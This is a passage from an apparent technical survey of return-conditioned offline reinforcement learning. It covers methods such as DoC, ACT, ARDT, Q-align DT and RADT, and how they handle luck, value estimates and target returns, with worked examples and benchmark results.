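The proof depends on a lemma about whole trajectories: those with label z in the data have the same distribution as those the policy produces when it runs on z. The probability of a recorded trajectory τ with label z is a product over its steps,

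P(τ | z) = Π P(a | h, z) · P(r, s′ | h, a, z).

As in the argument for ESPER, perfect training makes the first factor equal to the policy's action probabilities, and the constraint removes z from the second factor, leaving the environment's probability. The product therefore equals the probability that the policy generates τ.

The policy must also never reach a history for which it has no examples. This requirement holds by induction. In a history that occurs in the data under z, the policy takes only actions that occur there under z. Every possible environment response to such an action also occurs under z, because otherwise z would carry information about the environment's randomness. The next history therefore also occurs in the data under z.

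Since the distributions match, so do the average returns. The lemma also implies that the spread of returns and the share of episodes above any threshold should match, which the theorem does not state. A user could therefore use the recorded returns under z to judge all three ways of meeting a target.

Yang and colleagues' guarantee for policies without memory, described in the previous section, also applies to DoC. Its proof starts from the known result that for any policy with memory, some policy without memory takes each action in each state as often, and so has the same average return.

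To apply this result, Yang and colleagues imagine a deterministic environment in which the agent chooses the reward and next state along with the action. The constraint on z holds automatically there because nothing is random, so a policy without memory can achieve V(z). Because z carries no information about the real environment's randomness, the imagined agent chooses rewards and next states with the same probabilities as the real environment. The real policy therefore achieves V(z) too.

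This version guarantees only the average return, as the earlier example with two successive choices showed. A user who cares about the result of each episode should therefore give the policy the history.

### Choosing z at run time

A user can't choose z directly because it is a list of numbers with no obvious meaning. DoC therefore trains two more networks: a prior that generates plausible values of z from the starting state, and a value function that predicts V(z), trained by minimizing the squared error against recorded returns. The prior learns to match the encoder, but unlike in a variational autoencoder, this training doesn't change the encoder. At run time, DoC samples several values of z from the prior, predicts V(z) for each, and runs the policy on the one with the highest prediction.

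An agent meant to hit a target g would instead pick the z whose predicted value is closest to g. Yang and colleagues' experiments didn't test this small change to the algorithm. If the theorem's assumptions held, the expected return would miss g only by the distance to the nearest available value. In the gambling task, the values for the three actions are −5, −2.5 and 1, so a target of −1 would give an expected return of −2.5. Choosing at random between two values of z could close the gap. Taking a₂ with probability 3/7 and a₁ otherwise gives −1 on average, though with a wider spread.

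Errors in the value function would also make the policy miss its target. The original rule picks the highest of many noisy predictions, which is likely to be too high, so the policy tends to achieve less than predicted. Choosing the prediction closest to a moderate target should reduce this bias, because it doesn't favour extreme errors. The user could also choose between behaviours with the same average return. In the four-state example from the first section, the coin toss and the longer route would both have a value of 1 but different values of z, and the recorded returns would show which one always returns 1.

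### What the experiments found

Yang and colleagues compared DoC with the Decision Transformer (DT) and with a variational method that learns a similar z. They tested the methods in three kinds of environment and averaged results over five random seeds.

The first was the two-armed bandit described earlier, where the better arm gives a reward with probability 1 − p but makes up a fraction p of the data. They trained on 1,000 pulls for values of p from 0.1 to 0.5. Return conditioning and a policy that imitated only the rewarded pulls both chose between the arms at random. DoC's average reward was close to the best possible for every p. The variational method did about as well when p was small, but was sensitive to β when p was close to 0.5.

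The second was FrozenLake, a small grid world where the agent slips on ice. Each action moves the agent in the intended direction with probability p, and otherwise to one side. Yang and colleagues varied p and collected 100 trajectories at each level from a trained agent, replacing 30%, 50% or 70% of its actions with random ones.

- With 30% random actions, all three methods performed similarly.
- With 50%, DoC was ahead at every level of slipping.
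- With 70%, the other two methods were hardly better than plain imitation, while DoC still performed reasonably well.

This pattern makes sense because a skilled agent's successes mostly reflect its skill. When an agent behaves more randomly, a good result depends more on where it happened to slip, so removing luck from z can help more.

The third set consisted of simulated robots. For Reacher, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, Yang and colleagues added noise to each action before it reached the simulator, during both data collection and testing. For AntMaze, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to about a tenth of the rewards. Over 1,000 steps, this noise adds up to a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the target return they gave DT. DoC and the variational method generally did better than DT, and DoC's advantage was clearest on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. With β = 1,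 the variational method could fail on Reacher.

The comparison with DT doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. DT received one fixed, high target per task, such as 6,000 on HalfCheetah, while DoC could compare many values of z before acting. The comparison with the variational method is more informative, but Yang and colleagues tried only 0.1, 1 and 10 for its β. By the calculation above, the two losses are most alike when β is between 0.1 and 1, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap.

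These tests all measure how much reward the policies earned, but none compares the return DoC achieved with the V(z) it predicted, which would have tested the consistency theorem directly. Also, in most experiments z summarized only the next 20 steps (5 in Reacher), whereas the theorem is about entire episodes.

### Limits and later methods

*Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) lists two major problems with the Decision Transformer, randomness and the lack of stitching. DoC addresses only the first, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Each z describes a behaviour that occurs in recorded episodes, so the search at run time can find the best of these but can't combine parts of several. Like ESPER, DoC can't detect luck that comes from information hidden from the agent, since the theorem's first assumption excludes it.

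More recently, Luo, Pettet and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction*, learn a set of codes that each stand for three consecutive actions. They hide the return from the encoder so that the same actions from the same state get the same code. Otherwise, those actions might get different codes depending on luck, and the agent would favour the lucky ones. A tree search then samples several possible results for each code and averages them.

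On twelve datasets from noisy versions of Hopper and Walker, this method had a mean score of 68.6, compared with 61.5 for Conservative Q-Learning and 46.3 for the Trajectory Transformer, which searches for high predicted returns without averaging over luck. Luo and colleagues didn't compare it with DoC or ESPER. Because the method averages during the search, the codes don't have to be perfectly free of luck, but each decision takes more computation. The method searches for the highest return, though its estimates could in principle be used to find a return close to a target.

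Another way to keep future randomness out of z is to predict it from the past. *DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict a summary of the future from recent states and actions, and conditions the policy on a sample from that prediction. Because the sample is drawn using only the past, it can't reveal how later chance events turned out in a particular episode. It also can't reveal which of several possible actions the agent took next, so it is no use as a command. After this training, Ni and colleagues steer the policy towards reward using a value network and new interaction with the environment.

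Other methods separate what the agent controls from what it doesn't within the state rather than the outcome. *CF-JEPA* (2026) divides its representation of an image into a part that actions affect and a part that changes by itself, and plans with only the first. This suits visual distractions such as a moving background. It would be dangerous at a traffic light, which the driver doesn't control but has to obey. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) learns to identify the variables an agent can control independently, but acknowledges that some relevant variables may not be controllable. DoC avoids this problem because its policy receives the full history and its constraint applies only to what z reveals about the future.

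A learned variable can also encode luck because of what it has to predict. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) studies models that infer an unrecorded action from two successive video frames by learning to reconstruct the second frame. It proves that, for a linear model, the best solution always includes outside noise in the inferred action, because the model can't reconstruct the frame without that noise. In DoC, z only has to help predict actions, so removing luck from z need not make those predictions worse.

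Research on credit assignment, which asks how much each action contributed to a result, puts the opposite constraint on the learned variable. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learns a variable that must contain only information the agent did not cause, such as a teammate's skill, and uses it to correct the estimated benefit of an action. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) splits the return into a part the agent caused and a part outside its control. In a task with one decision, adding the agent's part to the average return gives each action's expected return, which is the label ESPER's clusters produce in the gambling task.

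## Tying actions to the target with value estimates

ESPER and DoC keep luck from influencing the policy by changing its input. Other methods keep the return target, or something close to it, as the input and train another network to estimate each action's average return. If the policy responds to a target of 100 with an action that returns 1 on average, training can use the estimate to detect and correct the mismatch. Liu and colleagues also estimate returns, but only to choose a better target at run time.

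### Which value to estimate

Some of these methods use V^π(s) as well as Q^π(s, a), the expected return-to-go after action a under policy π. V^π(s) is the average of Q^π over the actions π would take in s. The *advantage*, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), is how much better a is than the actions π takes in s, on average. In the gambling task, the three actions have Q values of −5, −2.5 and 1. The behaviour policy takes them equally often, so V is −2.17 and the advantage of a₂ is 3.17.

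In longer episodes, the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. The simplest estimate, Q^β, comes from fitting a network to the recorded returns and assumes that the behaviour policy chooses the later actions. Temporal-difference learning can instead estimate Q*, which assumes that the agent takes the best later actions, usually limited to those in the data.

Q^β and Q* can give different rankings, as in the earlier environment with a good state and a mediocre one. Q^β is higher for the mediocre state because the behaviour policy averages 0.5 there, but only about 0.11 in the good state, where it soon makes a mistake. Q* is higher for the good state because the best policy earns twice as much there.

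### A critic that predicts a mean and a spread

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, fit a value network, or critic, to recorded returns. Given the history and an action, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the return-to-go. They then train a Decision Transformer to minimize

‖a − â‖² + α · w · ((g − μ) / σ)².

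Here a is the recorded action, g is the recorded return-to-go, and â is the policy's action when g is its target. The critic predicts μ and σ for â. The first term is ordinary imitation, which keeps the policy away from unfamiliar actions whose returns the critic may overestimate. The second term penalizes actions whose average return is far from the target. The weight w can be larger for shortfalls than for overshoots, which pushes the policy towards actions that return slightly more than g.

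The two-armed bandit, where imitation can't choose between the arms at a target of 1, shows how the penalty works. If the good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad arm does so with probability 0.1, both have a standard deviation of 0.3. The squared term is then (0.1/0.3)² ≈ 0.11 for the good arm and (0.9/0.3)² = 9 for the bad one. In experiments with 10,000 pulls, Wang and colleagues found that the critic-guided policy came close to the best possible reward, while the plain Decision Transformer did not.

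This bandit is their only test with randomness, and it can't show the effect of dividing by σ because both arms have the same spread. In the lottery, a₁ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 10, while a₂ always returns 10. A target of 100 is about 10 standard deviations above the mean of a₁. For a₂, the gap of 90 is divided by a spread close to zero, so the penalty is much larger. Both terms of the loss therefore favour a₁, the losing gamble, unless the critic estimates the spread of a₂ at more than about 9. Wang and colleagues use the same lottery to illustrate how value estimates should lead to a₂, and they would if the penalty used the plain difference g − μ. Their penalty also favours a₂ when the target is 10.

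The critic's training has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues' method can give more weight to high recorded returns, to learn more from good behaviour, but in a random environment this also gives more weight to lucky outcomes. In the lottery, weights of 0.7 above the mean and 0.3 below it would raise the predicted mean of a₁ from 1 to 2.3.

*Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a preprint by Wang and colleagues, presents a method that aims to meet any commanded return or slightly exceed it. When they varied the target on simulated robots, the returns followed it more closely than the Decision Transformer's did, although they show this in plots and give no average error. Across nine D4RL locomotion datasets, the total score rose from 699 to 742, and 29 points of that gain came from a single Hopper dataset. For these scores, according to the appendix,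 the evaluation tried targets from zero to twice the original one and kept the best setting for each task.

### Conditioning on advantage

*ACT* replaces the target return with a target advantage. It first learns Q and V by temporal-difference learning, using only recorded actions. It then labels each recorded action with its estimated advantage and trains a transformer to predict the action from the history and the label. At run time, another network predicts roughly the highest advantage available in the current state and passes it to the policy. The method therefore aims only for high returns, and the user doesn't set a target.

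The paper uses two kinds of label. One is the difference Q(s, a) − V(s), which averages over what happens after the action. The other, generalized advantage estimation, uses the rewards received along the trajectory, with a parameter λ that sets how far ahead they count. With λ = 1 and no discounting, this label equals the recorded return-to-go minus V(s).

This choice determines whether luck affects the labels. In the gambling task, the first kind labels every play of a₁ with −0.33 and every play of a₂ with 3.17. The second labels a winning play of a₁ with 1 − (−2.17) = 3.17, the same as a₂. A policy conditioned on 3.17 would then gamble a third of the time, as ordinary return conditioning does with a target of 1. *ACT* uses the first kind in its random environments and the second in its deterministic and delayed-reward ones, so the user has to know which kind of task they have.

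Advantages could also be used to request a moderate return. For episodes without discounting, a standard result states that

J(π) − J(π′) = expected sum of A^π′(s, a) over an episode run with π.

*ACT* uses the result to explain why asking for positive advantages improves on π′. A user who wanted a return of g could instead ask for advantages that add up to g − J(π′). In the gambling task, asking for an advantage of −0.33 would produce a₁ and an average return of −2.5. This would also work in a random environment if suitable actions exist in every state the agent reaches.

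*ACT* tests its method under randomness on the puzzle game 2048 and on four simulated robots with noise added to their actions. It reports a 100% success rate on 2048, where ESPER had scored 0.81, and better results than the Decision Transformer on these robots.

### When the luck is an opponent's mistake

For games, *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* proves that a policy conditioned on an outcome achieves it if the opponent behaves as it did in the recorded episodes with that outcome. If those episodes are wins against weak play, the guarantee does not apply against a stronger opponent.

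The method, ARDT, therefore uses worst-case labels, which assume that both sides play as well as possible after the action. To estimate these labels, it trains one network to predict close to the lowest value over the opponent's recorded replies and another to predict close to the highest value over the agent's later actions. A setting α controls how extreme the estimates are. At 0.5 the labels become averages, as in ESPER, and near 0 they assume a nearly perfect opponent.

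If an opponent chooses the payouts in the gambling task, the labels for the three actions are −15, −6 and 1. Only a₂ has the label 1, so a policy with that target always takes it. With a lower target such as −6, an action with that label returns at least −6 whatever the opponent does. This fits the threshold definition of meeting a target better than the average one. The experiments vary the target in a few small games, but their aim is the highest return the agent can guarantee.

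In Connect Four, ARDT's average return was 0.55 against an opponent that played optimally 30% of the time, 0.11 at 50% and 0.02 at 70%. The Decision Transformer averaged 0.18, −0.28 and −0.57 against the same opponents. Both lost every game against a perfect opponent. In simulated robot tasks where an adversary interfered with the movements, ARDT had the best worst-case return on five of nine datasets. ESPER, which averages over the opponent's behaviour, was best on three, so averaging was often good enough.

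In these tests, nothing is random except the players' own choices. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* gives an example where chance makes the labels too high. The agent can take a safe action worth 8 or a risky one. After the risky action, the opponent's best reply leads to a state worth 5 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 15 with probability 0.1. The risky action is therefore worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, so the safe action is better. But ARDT's second network estimates the highest value that followed an action, even if it was reached by luck, so the label for the risky action tends towards 15.

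The paper's own method, CART, avoids this by averaging over chance outcomes. In five small random games, it had a better average worst-case return than ARDT when given high targets.

### Q-align DT: keeping targets and values in the same order

Q-align DT is the method from *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* that ties higher targets to actions with higher estimated value. It aims to make the achieved return follow the target across its whole range. Formally, training minimizes the usual imitation loss subject to

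∂Q(s, π(s, g)) / ∂g ≥ 0.

Computing this derivative would be slow, so the training program compares two targets instead. It adds a random number δ to every return-to-go in the input and gets a second action, â_δ, in addition to the original action â. If δ is positive, Q(s, â_δ) should be at least Q(s, â), and if δ is negative, it should be at most Q(s, â). The program adds a penalty only when this order is wrong. The penalty is |Q(s, â_δ) − Q(s, â)| multiplied by a weight λ, and the program uses it to adjust only the second action.

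The requirement constrains only the order of returns, so a policy that always achieved half its target would satisfy it, as would one that ignored the target. Only imitation trains the policy to match the target's size. Most of the random changes to the target are very large. For Hopper, δ has a standard deviation of 10,000 in units of reward, while the reference maximum return is about 3,200. The penalty therefore often compares a recorded target with one far outside the possible range.

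In the gambling task, a policy that satisfied the requirement could respond to targets of −15, −6, 1 and 5 with a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₂, for average returns of −5, −2.5, 1 and 1. This would remove the worst failure of return conditioning, where raising the target from 1 to 5 makes the policy choose the worst gamble. But the penalty would have to outweigh imitation at a target of 5, because every recorded return of 5 came from a₀. Three of the four targets would still be inconsistent, since no action meets them on average.

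#### Training the critic with raised targets

The critic learns alongside the policy. After a step with reward r and next state s′, the critic's target value is

r + γ · min Q′(s′, π′(s′, g + Δ)).

Q′ and π′ are slowly updated copies of the critic and policy, γ is a discount factor, and taking the minimum over two critics reduces overestimation. The new element, Δ, is a fixed positive amount added to the return-to-go so that the critic estimates what happens if the agent next acts as it would under a higher target. The paper proves that, in an idealized setting, the critic is close to Q^β when Δ = 0 and converges to Q* within the recorded actions when Δ is large enough to put the target above every recorded return.

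A further theorem shows that a sufficiently high target is equivalent to maximizing Q. Above the highest recorded return, the policy has no examples to imitate, so only the ordering penalty remains. This penalty reaches zero only if no recorded action has a higher estimated value than the one the policy chooses. The proof assumes a fixed critic and data that contain every possible action in every state, which never happens with continuous actions. Even so, the theorem implies that the same trained model can follow a moderate target or maximize Q, depending on the number the user enters.

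#### How closely it follows the target

The experiments tested targets from the lowest to the highest reference return for each robot, in steps of 100, and averaged 30 episodes per target. The table gives the root mean squared difference between target and achieved scores, on D4RL's scale from 0 (random) to 100 (expert). The "medium-replay" data come from the training history of a partly trained policy. QT is a transformer trained to favour actions with high estimated value, regardless of the target return.

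| Dataset | Decision Transformer | QT | Q-align DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 30.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 29.2 | 28.1 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 19.8 | 21.2 | 1.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.4 | 39.7 | 10.1 |
| Hopper, medium | 16.1 | 31.4 | 8.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 16.9 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 18.7 | 35.9 | 6.4 |
| Walker, medium | 30.7 | 38.3 | 6.3 |
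| Walker, medium-expert | 18.9 | 63.7 | 6.8 |
| Mean | 21.4 | 34.2 | 9.0 |

A policy that ignored its target and always scored 50 would have an error of about 29. The Decision Transformer does no better on three of the nine datasets, and QT is worse on average. Value estimates that only push a policy towards high returns can therefore make it follow its target less closely. RADT, which changes the network's attention to the target, had a mean error of 18.6 but beat Q-align DT on two of the Hopper datasets.

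Much of Q-align DT's remaining error on HalfCheetah probably comes from targets it can't reach. Its best score with the medium data was about 65. A policy that met every target up to 65 and scored 65 on every higher one would have an error of about 12, close to the reported 12.4.

Q-align DT also adds a small convolution layer to the network, but this explains only a little of the improvement. The layer alone reduced the Decision Transformer's mean error from 21.4 to 19.3, while the ordering penalty alone reduced it to 12.8.

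Another experiment used the target return to make a model run at chosen speeds, although it had been trained only to run fast. It averaged −142 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, compared with −765 for the Decision Transformer. The targets had to be calibrated, but this was easy. The researchers first tried 40 targets at each of the slowest and fastest speeds to find the ones that worked, then interpolated between them.

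All these errors use average returns, so they measure consistency. The robots all have deterministic dynamics, and the paper has no test with added randomness. Q-align DT's critic averages over random outcomes in principle, but the results don't show whether the method would follow targets as closely in a random environment.

### What the value estimates cost

Temporal-difference learning brings back the instability that return conditioning was meant to prevent. Wang and colleagues avoid this instability by fitting their critic directly to recorded returns, but the critic then estimates Q^β, so it would favour the mediocre state in the earlier example. *ACT* and Q-align DT can learn that the good state is better and can stitch together parts of different trajectories, but they need temporal-difference learning to do so.

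This dependence does the most harm when rewards are rare. *ACT* compared methods on four robot datasets with all the reward moved to the last step. The Decision Transformer averaged 88.0 and *ACT* 81.7, while the value-based methods Implicit Q-Learning and Conservative Q-Learning averaged 62.7 and 13.4. For Q-align DT, the correlation between predicted values and actual returns was 0.94 on a Hopper dataset but only 0.26 on an AntMaze dataset, where the only reward is for reaching the goal. An ordering based on such weak predictions gives the policy little guidance.

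Q-align DT is also sensitive to how its critic is trained and used. When the critic stayed fixed after its initial training, the error on the medium datasets rose from 9.2 to 28.0. Most of the increase came at low targets, where the robot fell over in the first few steps and earned almost nothing. Another version rewarded the policy for widening the gap in value even when the order was already right, and its score on Walker fell from 95 to 14. Adding random noise to the critic's estimates did much less harm, probably because the method uses only their order.

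Errors in the critic matter most at high targets. When the target is within the range of recorded returns, imitation still keeps the policy close to actions in the data. Above that range, Q-align DT relies on the critic alone, so it tends to choose the actions the critic overestimates most.

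## Choosing the target and making the network follow it

A return-conditioned policy can miss its target even when nothing is random and many recorded episodes achieve that return. One reason is that the network may give the target little weight. In the recorded episodes, the state and previous actions often predict the next action well on their own, because they reveal which behaviour policy was acting, so adding the return barely reduces the training loss. At run time, the history comes from the agent's own actions, so a policy that starts out acting like an expert may continue to do so whatever the target is.

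Srivastava and colleagues found that plain networks, which take the command as another input next to the state, gave very inconsistent results with UDRL. Such a network can lower its training loss while ignoring the command, especially early on, when the recorded episodes are very similar. The researchers made the command hard to ignore by having it multiply other parts of the computation. In one version, the network uses the command to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each unit in a layer, then multiplies the unit's output by that number. In the other, it uses the command to compute the layer's weights.

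### A separate path for the return

*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) traces a similar fault in the Decision Transformer to its attention mechanism. For each item in the sequence, a transformer computes weights over that item and the earlier ones, then takes a weighted average of their contents. The weights add up to one, so any weight on states and actions leaves less for returns.

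A Decision Transformer trained on recordings of Ant, a simulated walking robot, put most of its first-layer attention weight on states. It was then run with various target returns. Each time, the return-to-go (the target minus the reward earned so far) fell in nearly a straight line and ended far below zero, so the robot overshot every target and didn't slow down once it had earned enough. This overshooting is strong evidence that the return-to-go had little influence on the robot's actions, which small attention weights alone don't prove.

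Their method, RADT, removes the returns from the main sequence and brings them back in two ways.

1. A second attention step lets each state and action draw on the returns-to-go alone. The weights still add up to one, but all of the weight now goes to returns.
2. At each time step, small networks compute a scale γ and a shift β from the current return-to-go g. If x is the normalized list of numbers that represents a state or action, the model replaces it with (1 + γ(g)) · x + β(g).

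Tanaka and colleagues define the error as E|g − R|, the per-episode accuracy defined in the first section. For each dataset, they tested seven equally spaced targets from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of recorded returns, and rescaled returns so that these two ends are 0 and 100. For comparison, a policy that always returned 50 would have an average error of about 29. The table gives the average error of the Decision Transformer first, then that of RADT.

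| Robot | Medium-replay data | Medium-expert data | Medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.2 → 3.5 | 22.0 → 9.2 | 37.3 → 26.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 7.2 → 1.8 | 17.0 → 10.6 | 36.9 → 36.3 |
| Hopper | 12.2 → 4.4 | 12.9 → 4.8 | 16.3 → 6.5 |
| Walker | 8.1 → 4.0 | 17.2 → 11.0 | 23.6 → 10.8 |

The average error over the twelve robot datasets fell by about 45%. On Atari games, it fell from 21.8 to 11.9 on Breakout, from 20.4 to 10.4 on Pong, from 42.5 to 21.0 on Seaquest and from 184.1 to 40.7 on Qbert. The paper puts the overall reduction on Atari at 65.5%, but Qbert accounts for much of this, and the Decision Transformer's error on Qbert varied greatly between training runs. Without Qbert, the reduction is about 50%. The paper's introduction gives reductions of 54.9% for the robots and 34.4% for Atari, which don't match its tables. The Decision Transformer's error on Pong is also a reason for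 caution about the original Decision Transformer paper, in which Chen and colleagues reported an almost perfect match between target and return on that game.

RADT barely helped on HalfCheetah with medium data. Its error of 36.3 is about what a policy would get by ignoring the target and always achieving a return of 80. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the extremely uneven distribution of returns in that dataset, and a better architecture can't supply the missing examples. A lack of examples may also explain why RADT improved only slightly on the Decision Transformer in the Q-align DT experiments, because the targets in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* included returns that some of the datasets hardly contain.

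Tanaka and colleagues also removed each part of RADT in turn. On the medium-replay robot data, the scale and shift alone reduced the Decision Transformer's error by 41% to 81%, while the attention step alone reduced it by 7% to 68%. On Atari, the attention step alone did at least as well as the scale and shift alone. RADT took about 28% longer to train than the Decision Transformer.

### Only the latest return-to-go matters

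The scale and shift use only the return-to-go of the same step, whereas the Decision Transformer also takes a window of earlier ones as input. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that the earlier ones are redundant. Consecutive returns-to-go differ by the reward received between them, so an input of 10, 7 and 5 gives the model the current return-to-go, 5, and two past rewards, 3 and 2. Past rewards don't indicate how much return the user still wants. In the standard model of a partly observed environment, they also add no information about the current state beyond what past observations and actions provide.

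The argument fails if rewards carry information that the observations lack. For example, two states may look the same but give different rewards, so they can be told apart only by the reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest adding the reward to the observation in such cases. The argument also fails if the user changes the target during the episode for reasons the model can't infer from the history.

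DDT gives the transformer only observations and actions, which shortens its input by a third. The latest return-to-go then scales and shifts the transformer's final output just before the model predicts the action, much as in RADT. DDT averaged 82.6 on nine D4RL datasets, compared with 75.0 for the Decision Transformer. Nearly half of the gain came from one Hopper dataset, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4.

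Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the redundant inputs harm performance, but another of their experiments casts doubt on this. When they kept the original architecture and blocked attention to all returns-to-go except the latest, the average score was 75.3, almost the same as before. The older returns-to-go therefore seem to be useless rather than harmful, and most of the improvement probably comes from how the latest one enters the network. None of these scores measures how close the return came to its target, so the experiments don't show whether DDT follows moderate targets better.

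On the puzzle game 2048, all three versions scored 0.93. The tie is expected because the only reward comes with the winning tile, so the return-to-go stays constant until then and there is nothing to remove. The Decision Transformer's score is surprisingly high, since Paster and colleagues reported 0.57 for return conditioning on the same data. A possible reason is that this version always takes the most probable action instead of sampling one. In the gambling task, that rule would make a policy with a target of 1 always take a₂, which it otherwise takes two thirds of the time. But if the behaviour policy had taken a₁ in 90% of episodes, the same rule would make the policy always take a₁, the losing gamble.

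### Targets outside the data

Even a network that uses the target properly may be given one that no recorded episode reached. The reweighting formula then divides by P(g | s) = 0, so it doesn't define a policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that a target far above every observed return requires the network to extrapolate, and that the training objective doesn't constrain the result.

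A higher target can raise or lower the return a policy achieves, and a user can't tell in advance which will happen. Chen and colleagues obtained higher returns on Seaquest with higher targets, but in Liu and colleagues' tests, higher targets lowered RvS's score on the HalfCheetah medium dataset.

The simplest way to stay within the data is to ask for the highest recorded return. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) does this for its Decision Transformer baseline on several collections of robot tasks and games, and reports that one constant target per collection also worked decently. Asking for a multiple of the maximum relies on the policy extrapolating beyond the data. In a random environment, even the maximum may be due to luck, like a lottery win.

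The same paper found that a fixed target worked less well in grid worlds where the agent has to find a goal. Drawing a new target before each episode, from a normal distribution centred on 90 for the smallest grid, gave better results. The paper suggests that asking for a particular return makes the model favour particular goal locations. If a nearby goal allows a higher return, a target also implies a distance to the goal, which the user doesn't know.

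A percentile of the recorded returns is less sensitive to rare luck than the maximum, but it only removes luck that is rarer than the cut-off. If the lottery data contain equal numbers of plays of a₁ and a₂, only 0.5% of episodes return 100, and the 95th percentile is 10, which a₂ always earns. In the gambling task, a sixth of the episodes return 5, so the 95th percentile is 5 and the policy takes the worst gamble.

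### Letting a model choose the target

A model can also predict which returns are possible from the current situation. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) describes how Multi-Game Decision Transformer, a single model for many games, does this. The model predicts a distribution of returns, gives more weight to high returns on the assumption that they are more likely to come from an expert, and then samples a target.

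The weight grows exponentially with the return, so this assumption is dangerous when returns depend on luck. If we rescale the returns in the same lottery data to run from 0 to 1 and multiply each return's probability by exp(10 × return), the probability of choosing 100 as the target rises from 0.5% to about 98%. The policy would then nearly always play a₁, which returns 1 on average.

*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) uses a similar rule for the target, but first chooses how much history the policy receives. As in the earlier stitching example, a long history can keep an agent on a bad trajectory when a better one passes through the same state. The model therefore estimates the highest return the data support for each of several history lengths and uses the length with the highest estimate.

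This helps with stitching. Across six D4RL datasets, the method's average score was 63.4, compared with 52.5 for the Decision Transformer and 66.7 for Implicit Q-Learning, a value-based method. Varying the history length also worked better than fixing it. Over eight datasets, the total score was 570 with a variable length, 508 with a fixed length of 20 steps and 484 with a fixed length of 5. The method needs no rewards at run time because it estimates the return from the current sequence.

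The Elastic Decision Transformer aims for the highest return and doesn't take a target from the user. Its estimate of that return could still serve as an upper limit on a user's target in a deterministic environment, but the limit would be too high in a random one. For example, Wu and colleagues use expectile regression with a setting of 0.99, which gives an estimate of 50 for playing a₁ in the lottery, although the average return is 1.

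A user who can run test episodes can search for a target by trying several and keeping the one whose average return is closest to the desired return. Wachi and colleagues used such a search, with cautious test runs, to keep safety costs below a limit. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* also optimizes the target. A search corrects for a policy that consistently returns too much or too little, but it can't add behaviour that no target produces. In the gambling task, for example, no recorded target gives an average return above −0.17.

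### When the target moves out of reach

A sensible target can become impossible during an episode, because the program subtracts each reward from it. Suppose an episode has three steps. At each step, a cautious action earns 2 and a bold action earns 4, but a rare fault gives −6 instead. The user asks for 10, which two bold steps and one cautious step would earn.

If a fault occurs at the first step, the program subtracts −6 from 10, which raises the return-to-go to 16. The remaining two steps can earn at most 8. The new target is unattainable as *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* uses the term, because no action now has an expected return close to it. Even a perfect episode earns only 12, so the target is also higher than any return-to-go in the data, and the policy has to extrapolate.

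Srivastava and colleagues saw negative rewards make the desired return unachievable in only one common benchmark, LunarLander. The spacecraft receives negative rewards during flight, and subtracting them from the desired return raises it. During evaluation, the researchers therefore capped the desired return at an estimate of the highest return achievable in the environment. They also kept the desired horizon at one step or more so that it remained valid when episodes ran longer than planned.

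In the three-step example, this rule would lower the return-to-go from 16 to 12, which occurs in the data only at the first step and is still out of reach. A limit based on the current state and the remaining steps would lower it to 8. The policy would then take two bold actions and finish with a total of 2, the closest it can still get to 10. A high target after a loss can also make a policy take dangerous gambles, as a later section discusses.

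The return-to-go can also fall too low. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it survives and the target is 50, the return-to-go reaches zero after 50 steps. To hit the target exactly, the agent has to end the episode then, for instance by falling over. If it survives, the return-to-go becomes negative, which never happens in the data for such a task.

Leaving the target fixed creates a different problem if the training labels are returns-to-go. In a task that gives a reward of 1 per step, states that occur late in an episode appear in training only with low returns-to-go. At run time, the policy would reach those states with the original high target, a combination absent from the training data. Srivastava and colleagues criticize a related method, RCP-R, for this mismatch.

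### Asking for more or less than a number

A user who wants at least 50 doesn't need the agent to stop at 50. Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, add a third part to the UDRL command, which specifies whether the return should be less than, equal to or more than the given number. To create examples, they pair recorded episodes at random. If one episode returned 3 and another returned 5, the action from the second is an example of how to get more than 3. (Their formula, as printed, keeps the first episode's action, but the network could not have learned the three relations that way.)

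The first test of this used a bandit with six arms, where arm 1 always gives a return of 1, arm 2 always gives 2, and so on. After training, the policy mainly chose arm 4 when asked for "exactly 4", arm 3 for "less than 4" and arm 6 for "more than 4". It tended to choose the highest return that the command allowed.

In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the policy instead tended towards the low end of what the command allowed. Under "more than" commands, returns were only slightly above the desired number for most values, and under "less than" commands they were far below it. Under "exactly" commands, returns roughly matched the desired number but fell a little short when that number was high.

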